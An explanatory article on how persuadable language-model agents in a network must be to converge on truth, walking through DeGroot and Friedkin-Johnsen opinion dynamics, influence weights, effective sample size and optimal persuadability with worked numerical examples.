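# How persuadable AI agents must be for networks of them to converge on truth

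## Networks of agents that revise their opinions

A network of language-model agents is a group of AI systems, each running on a large language model, that exchange messages while working on a task. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a graph in which the nodes are agents and the edges are the channels between them. In software engineering, for instance, one agent may plan, another write the code and a third review it. The channel can be as simple as a shared folder, as in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), where agents without assigned roles left their findings for one another while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of *k* communicating agents matched the success rate of 4*k* agents working separately. The advantage could disappear when computing power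 was short or when the task gave no clear measure of progress.

How much a group gains from talking depends partly on its members' persuadability, meaning how far each agent moves its opinion towards the opinions it hears. An agent that never moves learns nothing from the others, but one that moves too far picks up their mistakes along with their knowledge. Most of the mathematics on this trade-off comes from opinion dynamics, a field that social psychologists, statisticians and economists built to describe people.

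In multi-agent debate, a common way of making language models exchange opinions, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran such debates in groups of three. One sample question was to find p in 24 = 2p, with 4, 8, 12 and 24 as choices. Each agent first answered alone and gave its reasoning in bullet points. It then read the other agents' responses and was prompted to treat their reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. After two rounds of revision, the researchers took the majority answer as the group's. The debates in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also consist of one independent answer and two revisions.

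Reading one another's answers made some groups of models more accurate and others less. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one of Mistral-7B scored 51.8% by majority vote before they read one another's answers and 43.6% afterwards. A group with GPT-4o-mini in place of one Llama improved from 57.8% to 63.4% after the same exchange. Across all the experiments, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. These are small models, far behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that discussion can lead a group to abandon a correct answer.

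Agreement among agents is weak evidence of truth. In this literature, "consensus" means only that all agents end with the same opinion, whether true or false. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes 1,000 agents that chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, though nobody rewarded agreement. Even when a right answer exists, a group can become confident in a wrong one. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight language models change their opinions and simulated populations of 10,000 agents that update in the same way. For four of the eight models, the population ended up confidently believing false claims.

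### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. The psychologist John French had published a special case in 1956, with the aim of measuring power in groups. An opinion in the model is a number, such as the probability that a claim is true. Each agent divides its attention among the agents it reads, possibly including itself, and the shares add up to 1. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, two economists writing about people, use this three-agent example:

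| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 1 splits its attention evenly between the other two, agent 2 reads only agent 1, and agent 3 reads only agent 2. In every round each agent replaces its opinion with the weighted average of the opinions it reads. If $T$ stands for the table and $p(t)$ for the list of opinions after round $t$, the rule is

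$$p(t) = T\,p(t-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(t) = T^t p(0).$$

Suppose the three agents start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In round 1, agent 1 moves to the midpoint of 0.6 and 0.3, agent 2 takes over agent 1's 0.9, and agent 3 takes over agent 2's 0.6. Repeating the step gives:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
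| 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The agents reach consensus at 0.66, although the mean of their initial opinions is 0.6. The gap arises because they do not get equal attention. An agent's influence weight is the share of the final opinion that comes from its initial opinion, and there is a short way to find it. Write $s$ for the row of influence weights, so that the final opinion is $s\,p(0)$. The group would end in the same place if one treated the opinions after round 1 as the starting point, so $s\,p(0)$ must equal $s\,T\,p(0)$ whatever the initial opinions were. That requires

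$$s = sT.$$

In words, an agent's influence is the sum of its readers' influence weights, each multiplied by the share of attention that the reader gives it. Agent 1 has one reader, agent 2, which gives it full attention, so $s_1 = s_2$. Agent 3 has one reader, agent 1, which gives it half, so $s_3 = s_1/2$. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and

$$\tfrac{2}{5}(0.9) + \tfrac{2}{5}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{5}(0.3) = 0.66.$$

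When attention is mutual and every agent divides it equally among its neighbours, the equation has an even simpler solution, in which an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours. In French's example, three agents stand in a line and each averages its opinion with those next to it. The middle agent averages three opinions, including its own, and the outer agents average two, so the influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

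Repeated averaging does not always end in consensus. Golub and Jackson's version of the theorem assumes that the network is strongly connected, so that a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other. Consensus then follows if and only if the network is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops of attention have no common divisor above 1. The example is aperiodic because it has a loop of two agents (1 and 2) and a loop of three. If agent 3 read agent 1 instead of agent 2, all loops would have even length. From the same initial opinions, agent 1 would alternate between 0.45 and 0.9 forever, and the other two would hold whichever value agent 1 did not. In a strongly connected network, such oscillation dies out if at least one agent gives some weight to its own current opinion.

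A network can reach consensus without being strongly connected. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the general condition, which allows for a fixed agent, one that influences others but never changes its own opinion. If a network has a single fixed agent and its opinion reaches everyone, directly or through others, everyone ends up holding that opinion. If two fixed agents disagree, consensus is impossible. An agent that gives equal weight to its own opinion and each of theirs ends up halfway between the two.

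### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Under DeGroot's rule an agent forgets where it started, except in so far as others carry its opinion back to it. In the 1990s the social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull to the initial opinion, and tested the resulting model on small and medium-sized groups of people. Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1, and $w_{ij}$ the attention it gives agent $j$. Its opinion $x_i$ then follows

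$$x_i(t+1) = \theta_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The factor $1-\theta_i$ is the agent's persuadability; Friedkin and Johnsen's word for it is susceptibility. At $\theta_i = 0$ the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at $\theta_i = 1$ it is a fixed agent. When the network is strongly connected and at least one agent has some stubbornness, the opinions converge to

$$x(\infty) = V x(0), \qquad V = \bigl(I - (I-\Theta)W\bigr)^{-1}\Theta,$$

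where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ the table of attention weights and $\Theta$ the matrix with the $\theta_i$ on its diagonal. Each row of $V$ adds up to 1, so every final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. But the rows usually differ, and the agents do not agree. With $\theta = 1/2$ for all three agents in the example, the opinions settle at about 0.74, 0.67 and 0.48. Their average is 0.63.

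An agent's influence weight can be defined here as the weight of its initial opinion in the group's average final opinion, which is the average of the agent's column in $V$. In the example with $\theta = 1/2$, the weights are about 0.36, 0.38 and 0.26, which are more equal than DeGroot's 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. At $\theta = 1$, no agent listens to the others and each weight is 1/3. If all agents are equally stubborn, the weights approach DeGroot's as their stubbornness shrinks towards zero.

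Stubbornness is easy to confuse with inertia, the weight an agent gives its *current* opinion in each round. Abedini and colleagues, who apply the model to language-model agents, keep the two apart in their formula:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i\,b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

Here $b_i$ is the agent's belief, $s_i$ is its initial belief (not an influence weight), $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness and $\alpha_i$ is its inertia. If all three agents in the example have an inertia of 0.99 and no stubbornness, they still reach consensus at 0.66, but their disagreement shrinks about 23 times more slowly. A stubbornness of just 0.01 leaves small, permanent differences between their beliefs.

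Unequal inertia does change the opinion the group converges on. If only agent 3 gives half its weight to its current opinion, and the other half to agent 2, solving $s = sT$ again yields 1/3 for every agent, and the group ends at 0.6. A slow agent eventually joins the consensus too, but its initial opinion has more influence because it keeps repeating roughly that opinion while the others are changing theirs.

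The literature uses "stubborn" for both attachment to the initial opinion and inertia. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses the word for any degree of attachment to the initial opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo reserve it for agents that never change their opinions. Abedini and colleagues define stubbornness as $\gamma_i$ but also call an agent stubborn when $\gamma_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i = 1$, meaning that its inertia keeps its opinion fixed. Part of the confusion goes back to Friedkin and Johnsen, who traditionally set an agent's stubbornness equal to the weight it gives itself, so that one number represented both properties.

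Studies disagree about whether language models follow either rule. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models reached consensus at values DeGroot's formula failed to predict, whereas Abedini and colleagues report a close fit to the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

### Truth and effective sample size

Nothing so far refers to a right answer. To bring one in, Golub and Jackson assume that there is a true value $\mu$ and that each agent starts with

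$$p_i(0) = \mu + e_i,$$

where the error $e_i$ is zero on average and independent of the other agents' errors. Averaging helps because independent errors tend to cancel. An error that all the agents share would survive any amount of averaging, so a good deal rests on the word "independent". Golub and Jackson call a growing network wise if every agent's final opinion gets arbitrarily close to $\mu$ as the number of agents increases, and they prove that this happens exactly when the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

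For a group of fixed size, accuracy is a matter of degree. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, work with human groups in mind and cover both the DeGroot and the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If agent $i$'s initial error has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and its influence weight is $s_i$, the group's average final opinion has variance $\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2$. When all agents are equally accurate this becomes $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$. A plain average of $N$ independent opinions has variance $\sigma^2/N$, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

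$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

the number of equally weighted independent opinions that would be as accurate as the group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, use this measure for language models. With weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 it is 25/9, or about 2.8, so the three agents lose little by talking. Concentrated influence costs far more. If one agent in a hundred has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, the hundred agents are worth about four.

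These claims are about averages over many questions. On a single question, the uneven weights may help. If the true value in the example had been 0.7, the move from 0.6 to 0.66 would have been an improvement.

### What should be accurate

One might want each agent to end with an accurate opinion, or only the average of their opinions to be accurate, or the group's majority vote. The best level of openness is not the same for these aims. The effective sample size shows the conflict between the first two, since one can compute it for a single agent's final opinion (from that agent's row in $V$) as well as for the average. For the three agents, with equally accurate and independent initial opinions and the same stubbornness throughout, the values are:

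| Stubbornness | Group's average | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 2.75 | 2.69 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.92 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the three opinions is most accurate when no agent listens to the others, because each opinion then gets equal weight. Discussion can at most match that accuracy, unless more accurate agents also carry more weight. Individual agents, however, need to be open to the others' opinions, since an agent that ignores them has only its own evidence. Agent 3 does gain from being a little stubborn, because the group gives too little weight to its evidence.

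Discussion can make more agents vote wrongly even when it brings the typical agent closer to the truth. Suppose the true value is 0.45 and three agents vote on whether it exceeds 0.5. With initial opinions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, two of them vote wrongly. After a DeGroot discussion all three hold an opinion of 0.66 and vote wrongly. The squared error of their average opinion has risen from 0.0225 to 0.0441, but the mean squared error of their individual opinions has fallen from 0.0825 to 0.0441. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) sets out the identity behind these figures. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Discussion shrinks the variance, so individuals can improve while the average stays the same or gets worse.

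Becker and colleagues studied groups of people, and their main finding is that discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even while it makes the average estimate more accurate. In their example, a committee can buy a piece of software for $100,000 or build it for an unknown cost that is actually lower. Before discussion, the members' mean estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% would vote against building. Afterwards, the mean is $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% would vote against building. Members of a majority seldom switch sides, so discussion tends to enlarge the majority whether or not it is right. Becker and colleagues therefore advise groups that must decide by vote to keep their members independent. Multi-agent debate of the kind Wynn and colleagues tested does the opposite, because the agents confer before voting.

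## The case for open agents when influence is spread widely

One answer is that agents should be completely open. In a large enough network, agents with no stubbornness who keep averaging their opinions can all get as close to the truth as one likes, provided that no single initial opinion keeps a sizeable share of the influence. Golub and Jackson proved this with people in mind. They saw it as grounds for optimism, because agents that follow a crude rule can end up about as accurate as perfectly rational ones.

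### The theorem

The theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger networks. In each, the initial opinions are independent and unbiased, as before, and lie between 0 and 1. Some agents may be more accurate than others, but every variance stays above a fixed positive number $\sigma^2$, so no agent's initial opinion can be arbitrarily accurate. Golub and Jackson let the discussion in each network run forever, then examine how the final opinions change as the networks grow. Those opinions converge to the true value $\mu$ if and only if the largest influence weight, $s_{\max}$, goes to zero.

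The proof is a law of large numbers for unequal weights. In a strongly connected network everyone ends at $X = \sum_i s_i\,p_i(0)$, which is right on average because each initial opinion is. An opinion between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\,s_{\max}\sum_i s_i = \tfrac14\,s_{\max}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

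$$P\bigl(|X-\mu|>\varepsilon\bigr) \le \frac{s_{\max}}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

If no agent has more than a thousandth of the influence, the group's estimate misses the truth by more than 0.1 at most 2.5% of the time. But an agent whose influence never falls below some positive level $s$ adds at least $s^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of that estimate, however many others join.

Since $\sum_i s_i^2$ lies between $s_{\max}^2$ and $s_{\max}$, the effective sample size lies between $1/s_{\max}$ and $1/s_{\max}^2$. The theorem therefore implies that the agents converge to the truth exactly when their effective sample size grows without limit.

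Stubbornness would spoil this for the individual agents. Suppose that $N$ equally accurate agents form a complete network, give everyone equal attention (themselves included) and all have stubbornness $\theta$. Each agent's final opinion is then $\theta$ times its own initial opinion plus $1-\theta$ times the group's mean, and the effective sample size of that opinion is

$$\frac{1}{\theta^2 + (1-\theta^2)/N}.$$

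When 101 agents are completely open, sharing opinions reduces each agent's expected squared error by a factor of 101. A stubbornness of 0.1 halves that factor to 50.5, and adding more agents can't raise it above 100. The average of all the opinions is equally accurate in both cases, so this argument for complete openness concerns only each agent's final belief.

The case for open agents depends heavily on their initial opinions being unbiased as well as independent. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, calls that assumption largely implausible and studies agents that give more weight to whoever was close to the truth on earlier topics. Even with this weighting, biased agents generally keep some influence, and if there are enough of them, the consensus can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

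### The star and the complete network

The rule that influence is proportional to the number of links, when attention is mutual and equally divided, follows from $s = sT$. Let $d_i$ be the number of agents that agent $i$ listens to, counting itself, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers. An agent $i$ that listens to $j$ gives it a share $1/d_i$ of its attention. If $i$ has influence $d_i/D$, it therefore passes on $1/D$, and $j$ has $d_j$ such listeners:

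$$\sum_{i \text{ listens to } j} \frac{d_i}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{d_i} = \frac{d_j}{D}.$$

So $s_i = d_i/D$ solves the equation. By the theorem, agents in networks of this kind converge to the truth if and only if the best-connected agent's share of all links goes to zero.

A star fails that test. Take one hub and 100 leaves, with everyone also listening to itself. (A team of AI agents that all exchange messages with one coordinator has this shape.) The hub listens to 101 agents and each leaf to two, so $D = 301$. The hub's influence is 101/301, or about 34%, and each leaf has 2/301, or 0.7%. The effective sample size is

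$$\frac{301^2}{101^2 + 100\cdot 2^2} = \frac{90{,}601}{10{,}601} \approx 8.5.$$

A star with $m$ leaves has an effective sample size of $(9m^2+6m+1)/(m^2+6m+1)$, which approaches 9 from below as $m$ grows. In a complete network of 101 agents, every influence weight is 1/101, the effective sample size is 101, and everyone has the best possible estimate after one round. A star of the same size loses more than nine-tenths of the group's information, although each leaf still does much better by talking than by keeping its own opinion, which has an effective sample size of 1.

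### Prominence, balance and dispersion

Attention is often one-sided or unequal, so Golub and Jackson look for more general signs of trouble. They call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some attention, directly or through a chain of others. Suppose that this share is at least $\alpha$ for every outsider, and let $s_B$ be the group's total influence. The outsiders have the remaining $1-s_B$ and pass on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of it, so

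$$s_B \ge \alpha(1-s_B), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_B \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

A hub that gets half of every leaf's attention must therefore have at least a third of the influence. If every agent gives a tenth of its attention to the same panel of five, the panel has at least 1/11 of the influence, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 605, even in a network of a million agents. If a group of bounded size keeps getting a fixed share of the other agents' attention as the network grows, the network cannot converge to truth.

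Influence can also concentrate in an agent that hardly anyone hears directly. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the agents stand in a line. Each gives most of its attention to the agent before it and the rest to the agent after it, except that the first agent gives the larger share to itself. If the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, each agent has a third of the influence of the one before it, and the first agent in a long line has about two-thirds of the total. The effective sample size is about 2, however long the line is.

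Two conditions together guarantee convergence to truth. The first, balance, requires that small groups receive no more than some fixed multiple of the attention they give to others. The size limit for a small group must grow without bound as the network grows, though it may grow very slowly. The star violates balance because the leaves give the hub the equivalent of 50 agents' full attention and the hub gives back the equivalent of about one. The line satisfies balance, since its head receives only three times as much attention as it gives, but it lacks the second condition, dispersion. Dispersion requires every group above a certain size to give some minimum amount of attention to any part of the network that contains almost everyone. The line fails this requirement because the agents near its head listen to nobody beyond the next in line.

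When both conditions hold, a small group cannot keep a large share of the influence. Balance limits how much attention the group gets from the other agents, who each have tiny influence, and dispersion requires the group to give some of its own attention to agents outside it.

### Speed and popularity

Quick agreement is no sign that a group has pooled its information well. Golub and Jackson show this with four simple societies. Here they are with 101 agents each:

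| How each agent divides its attention | Time to agree | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all agents | 1 round | 101 |
| All to one particular agent | 1 round | 1 |
| 99% to its own current opinion, 1% equally among all | 69 rounds to halve the disagreement | 101 |
| 99% to its own current opinion, 1% to one particular agent | 69 rounds to halve the disagreement | 1 |

Within a given network, however, speed and accuracy can conflict. In *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023) let agents weight each neighbour in proportion to $d^\alpha$, where $d$ is the neighbour's number of links. A positive $\alpha$ gives well-connected agents more weight, as when people defer to celebrities, and a negative $\alpha$ gives them less. They prove that a network with a few very well-connected agents and many poorly connected ones converges to the truth only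 if $\alpha$ is below some threshold, and that $-1$ is always low enough. In one example, a central agent has links to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ agents. The group converges to the truth under equal weighting ($\alpha = 0$), but at $\alpha = 2$ the central agent has half the influence.

In the star of 100 leaves, weights proportional to popularity ($\alpha = 1$) raise the hub's influence to 60% and cut the effective sample size from 8.5 to 2.8. Inversely proportional weights ($\alpha = -1$) reduce the hub's influence to 2% and raise the effective sample size to about 100, nearly the maximum. However, each leaf now puts 98% of its weight on its own current opinion, so the leaves need about 35 rounds to halve their differences, where one round was enough before. They still reach the consensus, because this is inertia rather than stubbornness. Cheng and colleagues find that favouring popular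 agents can also slow agreement when a group has several well-connected camps with different views.

### Double counting

The star network loses so much information because its agents mistake repetition for new evidence. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, named this failure persuasion bias and showed that it makes people's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. If errors follow a normal distribution, a statistician would also average the opinions once, weighting each source by its accuracy. The agents go wrong when they keep averaging as though their neighbours' revised opinions were new, independent evidence.

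This happens in the star. In round 1 the hub averages its own opinion with those of all 100 leaves, which gives it the best possible estimate, with an effective sample size of 101. Each leaf moves halfway to the hub's initial opinion. In round 2 the hub hears that initial opinion back from all 100 leaves and treats it as new information, so the effective sample size of its opinion drops to about 4. It then rises to about 14 in round 3 and swings up and down before settling at about 8.5. If the leaves had adopted the hub's opinion after round 1 and stopped there, the whole group would have kept the best possible estimate.

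DeMarzo and colleagues set a strict condition for a group of fixed size to make the best use of its information. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, explain that when agents are equally accurate, the consensus does this if and only if the attention each agent receives, including its own, adds up to exactly 1. Golub and Jackson can allow much more imbalance in attention because they require accuracy only in the limit of a large network.

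Brandts and colleagues also tested whether people double count repeated information. Groups of four received noisy clues about a number and exchanged estimates for 16 rounds, long enough for perfectly rational participants to pool everything they knew. In a circle, where the theory predicts equal influence, the estimates moved towards an equal weighting. In a lopsided network, the theory predicts weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, which give an effective sample size of 3.2 instead of 4. With practice, the participants came close to those weights, even though each had a map of the network and could in principle have corrected for the repetition.

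An earlier experiment, *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), had suggested that people also gain influence by listening to many others. When Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions on that study's unbalanced network, the simpler theory again accounted for the results.

### Agents that start with no opinion

Golub and Jackson assume that everyone starts with some evidence. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, which is motivated by the spread of news about products such as microcredit. In their model, an uninformed agent stays silent until a neighbour has an opinion. It then adopts that opinion, or the average if several neighbours have one, and afterwards updates by averaging, like everyone else. The influence of an initially informed agent is roughly the share of the network that first hears about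 the matter through it, with well-connected agents counting for more. Every agent that adopts an opinion this way then repeats it as if it were its own evidence.

This can keep a network that passes Golub and Jackson's test from converging to the truth. Banerjee and colleagues construct a branching tree inside a much larger ring, with spokes that join the tree's outermost branches to the ring. Every agent has only two or three links, so the group converges to the truth if everyone starts with an opinion. Suppose instead that only a few agents, chosen at random, start with one. Nearly all of them will be on the ring, and the opinion of the agent nearest a spoke will reach the tree first. That opinion then travels through the tree and out along the other spokes before the others have spread far. As the network grows, that agent's expected share of the influence approaches 100%.

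More even networks do much better. If agents link mostly to others nearby, with or without a few long-range shortcuts, the expected variance of the consensus stays within a constant factor of the best possible value. Banerjee and colleagues also simulated the process on the advice networks of 75 Indian villages, which had about 216 households each. When the informed households were scattered at random, the villages lost an average of 22.4% of the available information, measured by effective sample size. When all 20 informed households came from just three clusters, the loss was 34.4%, which left an effective sample size of about 13. The loss was larger because opinions in the middle of a cluster had few uninformed neighbours to reach. Both losses are moderate and much smaller than those in the ring and tree, but the simulation assumed that villagers follow the model's rule.

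### Agents that speak in turn

Order matters even more when each agent speaks only once. In Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, people decide one after another which of two answers is right. Each has some private evidence and sees the opinions of some predecessors, but wrongly takes every such opinion to rest on private evidence alone. Let $e_i$ be the strength of agent $i$'s evidence in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. If everyone sees all predecessors, the first four opinions are

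$$e_1, \qquad e_2+e_1, \qquad e_3+e_2+2e_1, \qquad e_4+e_3+2e_2+4e_1.$$

The fourth agent counts the first agent's evidence four times. Far along the sequence, the first agent has half the influence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, which gives an effective sample size of 3. A complete network of 101 agents is worth 101 opinions if they all speak at once and average what they hear, but only about 3 if they speak in turn and add it up.

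Here less openness helps. If each agent multiplies the log-odds of every earlier opinion by $q$, with $q$ between 0 and 1, the effective sample size approaches $1 + 2/q$. Dasaratha and He calculate the probability that the group ends up certain of the wrong answer as

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{q+2}{q}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and an agent with only its own evidence errs 16% of the time. At $q = 1$ the probability is 4.2%, and at $q = 1/4$ it is 0.13%. It keeps falling as $q$ shrinks, although agents with $q = 0$ would gain nothing from one another. The general condition resembles Golub and Jackson's, in that the group is sure to learn the truth only if every agent's influence on later agents fades to nothing. But early speakers have so many direct and indirect listeners that almost all common network models violate it.

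The same formula describes networks in which $q$ measures how densely the agents are linked, and Dasaratha and He tested its prediction on people. They placed participants in sequences of 40, where each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. Across 130 sequences of each kind, the last eight participants guessed correctly more often than people who saw no one else's guesses, by 12.6% in the sparse networks and 5.7% in the dense ones. Perfectly rational participants would not have shown such a gap. Density made no significant difference across all 40 positions, because early participants were more accurate in the dense networks, where they could see more guesses before these became very repetitive.

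## The case for matching openness to accuracy and position

Golub and Jackson take the agents' attention as given and ask whether the network spreads influence widely enough. Another approach is to keep an uneven network and make some agents more persuadable than others. Baković, Como and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Distributed Learning for Collective Wisdom Maximization*, calculate that each agent's persuadability should be proportional to its centrality times the variance of its error, so that central and inaccurate agents move the most. The paper comes from control theory and is about groups of people.

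### The optimal persuadability

Time runs continuously in the model, which the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed in the 1960s. Each agent moves towards the opinions it hears, faster when they are further away:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = z_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i).$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$, and $z_i > 0$ is agent $i$'s persuadability. An agent with a low $z_i$ is slow to change its opinion but not stubborn, so the agents always reach consensus in a strongly connected network. Their initial opinions are unbiased, with uncorrelated errors of variance $\sigma_i^2$.

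Let $\mu_i$ be agent $i$'s centrality, meaning the influence weight it would have if everyone were equally persuadable. Centralities have the property that $\sum_i \mu_i \sum_j W_{ij}(x_j - x_i) = 0$ whatever the opinions are. It follows that the sum $\sum_i (\mu_i/z_i)\,x_i$ stays constant throughout the discussion. Since everyone holds the same opinion at the end, that opinion must be an average of the initial ones with weights

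$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i/z_i}{\sum_j \mu_j/z_j}.$$

Halving an agent's persuadability doubles its influence relative to everyone else's. The variance of the consensus is

$$v(z) = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k^2\sigma_k^2/z_k^2}{\bigl(\sum_j \mu_j/z_j\bigr)^2}.$$

At the minimum, shifting a little influence from one agent to another must leave $\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2$ unchanged, which requires $s_i\sigma_i^2$ to be the same for every agent. Influence should therefore be proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, the usual measure of accuracy. Setting $\mu_i/z_i$ proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$ gives

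$$z_i = \alpha\,\mu_i\,\sigma_i^2 \quad\text{for any } \alpha > 0, \qquad v_{\min} = \frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}.$$

When all agents are equally accurate, the rule simply equalises their influence, as slowing down agent 3 did in the three-agent example.

Baković and colleagues illustrate the rule with six agents. The agents' centralities match those of a network in which they have 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 2 neighbours and each agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours. Agent 4 is the most central and the least accurate.

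| Agents | Centrality | Error variance | Best persuadability (agent 1 = 1) | Resulting influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.188 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.147 |

One can also apply only half of the rule, to see how much of the gain comes from position and how much from accuracy:

| Persuadability proportional to | Variance of the consensus |
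|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 0.199 |
| Error variance only | 0.191 |
| Centrality only | 0.178 |
| Centrality times error variance | 0.177 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from correcting for position, because the agents differ much more in position than in accuracy. Correcting only for accuracy leaves the consensus less accurate than the plain average of the initial opinions, which has a variance of 0.178.

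### Why there is no absolute level

The constant $\alpha$ can take any positive value. If every agent becomes twice as persuadable, the ratios $\mu_i/z_i$ keep their proportions, and the group reaches the same consensus in half the time. The model therefore specifies how persuadable agents should be relative to one another, but not overall.

However, the persuadabilities that produce the best consensus may be of little use to individual agents when a discussion has to stop early, because convergence can be slow. The same rule holds for agents that update in rounds, where persuadability is the fraction of DeGroot's step that an agent takes. In the star with 100 leaves, the hub has 50.5 times the influence of a leaf, so if all agents are equally accurate, the hub should be 50.5 times as persuadable. This raises the effective sample size of the consensus from 8.5 to 101. But even if the hub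 takes its full step, each leaf moves only 1/101 of the way towards the hub per round, and the leaves need about 70 rounds to halve their differences. After two rounds, the usual number of revisions in the debates described earlier, a leaf's opinion would still be about 98% its initial one.

### How agents could find the right values

A planner who knew every agent's centrality and error variance could set the persuadabilities directly. Baković and colleagues show that agents can also find them step by step if each knows its own centrality and error variance and those of some neighbours. These neighbours come from a second network, which can differ from the one that carries the opinions. Each agent gradually adjusts its persuadability to reduce a local version of $v(z)$ that counts only itself and those neighbours.

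To see why the method works, let $y_i = \mu_i\sigma_i^2/z_i$. The persuadabilities are optimal exactly when all agents have the same $y_i$, and each adjustment moves an agent's $y_i$ towards its neighbours' values. The agents are in effect averaging $y$ as they average their opinions, and they reach consensus on $y$ if the second network is strongly connected. In the simulation with six agents, they reach it despite a bottleneck between agents 3 and 4.

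Agents generally need more than local knowledge, because an agent's centrality generally depends on the whole network and someone has to compute it. The agents should also finish adjusting their persuadability before they start to exchange opinions. If they do both at once, their persuadabilities still converge to optimal values, but their opinions generally settle on a worse consensus.

Agents that care only about their own accuracy still have a reason not to claim too much influence. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) studies a game in which agents follow DeGroot's rule and each chooses its self-confidence, the weight it puts on its own current opinion, to minimise the variance of its own final opinion. As long as nobody ignores the others completely, all agents end with the same opinion and hence the same error. An agent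 that takes more influence than its accuracy warrants therefore makes everyone's final opinion worse, including its own.

Agents that choose selfishly therefore reach the group's optimum. In a strict equilibrium, any agent that changed its self-confidence alone would do worse. Como and colleagues prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the choices for which one minus self-confidence is proportional to centrality times error variance. If randomly selected agents keep switching to their best reply, their choices converge to this set from any starting point.

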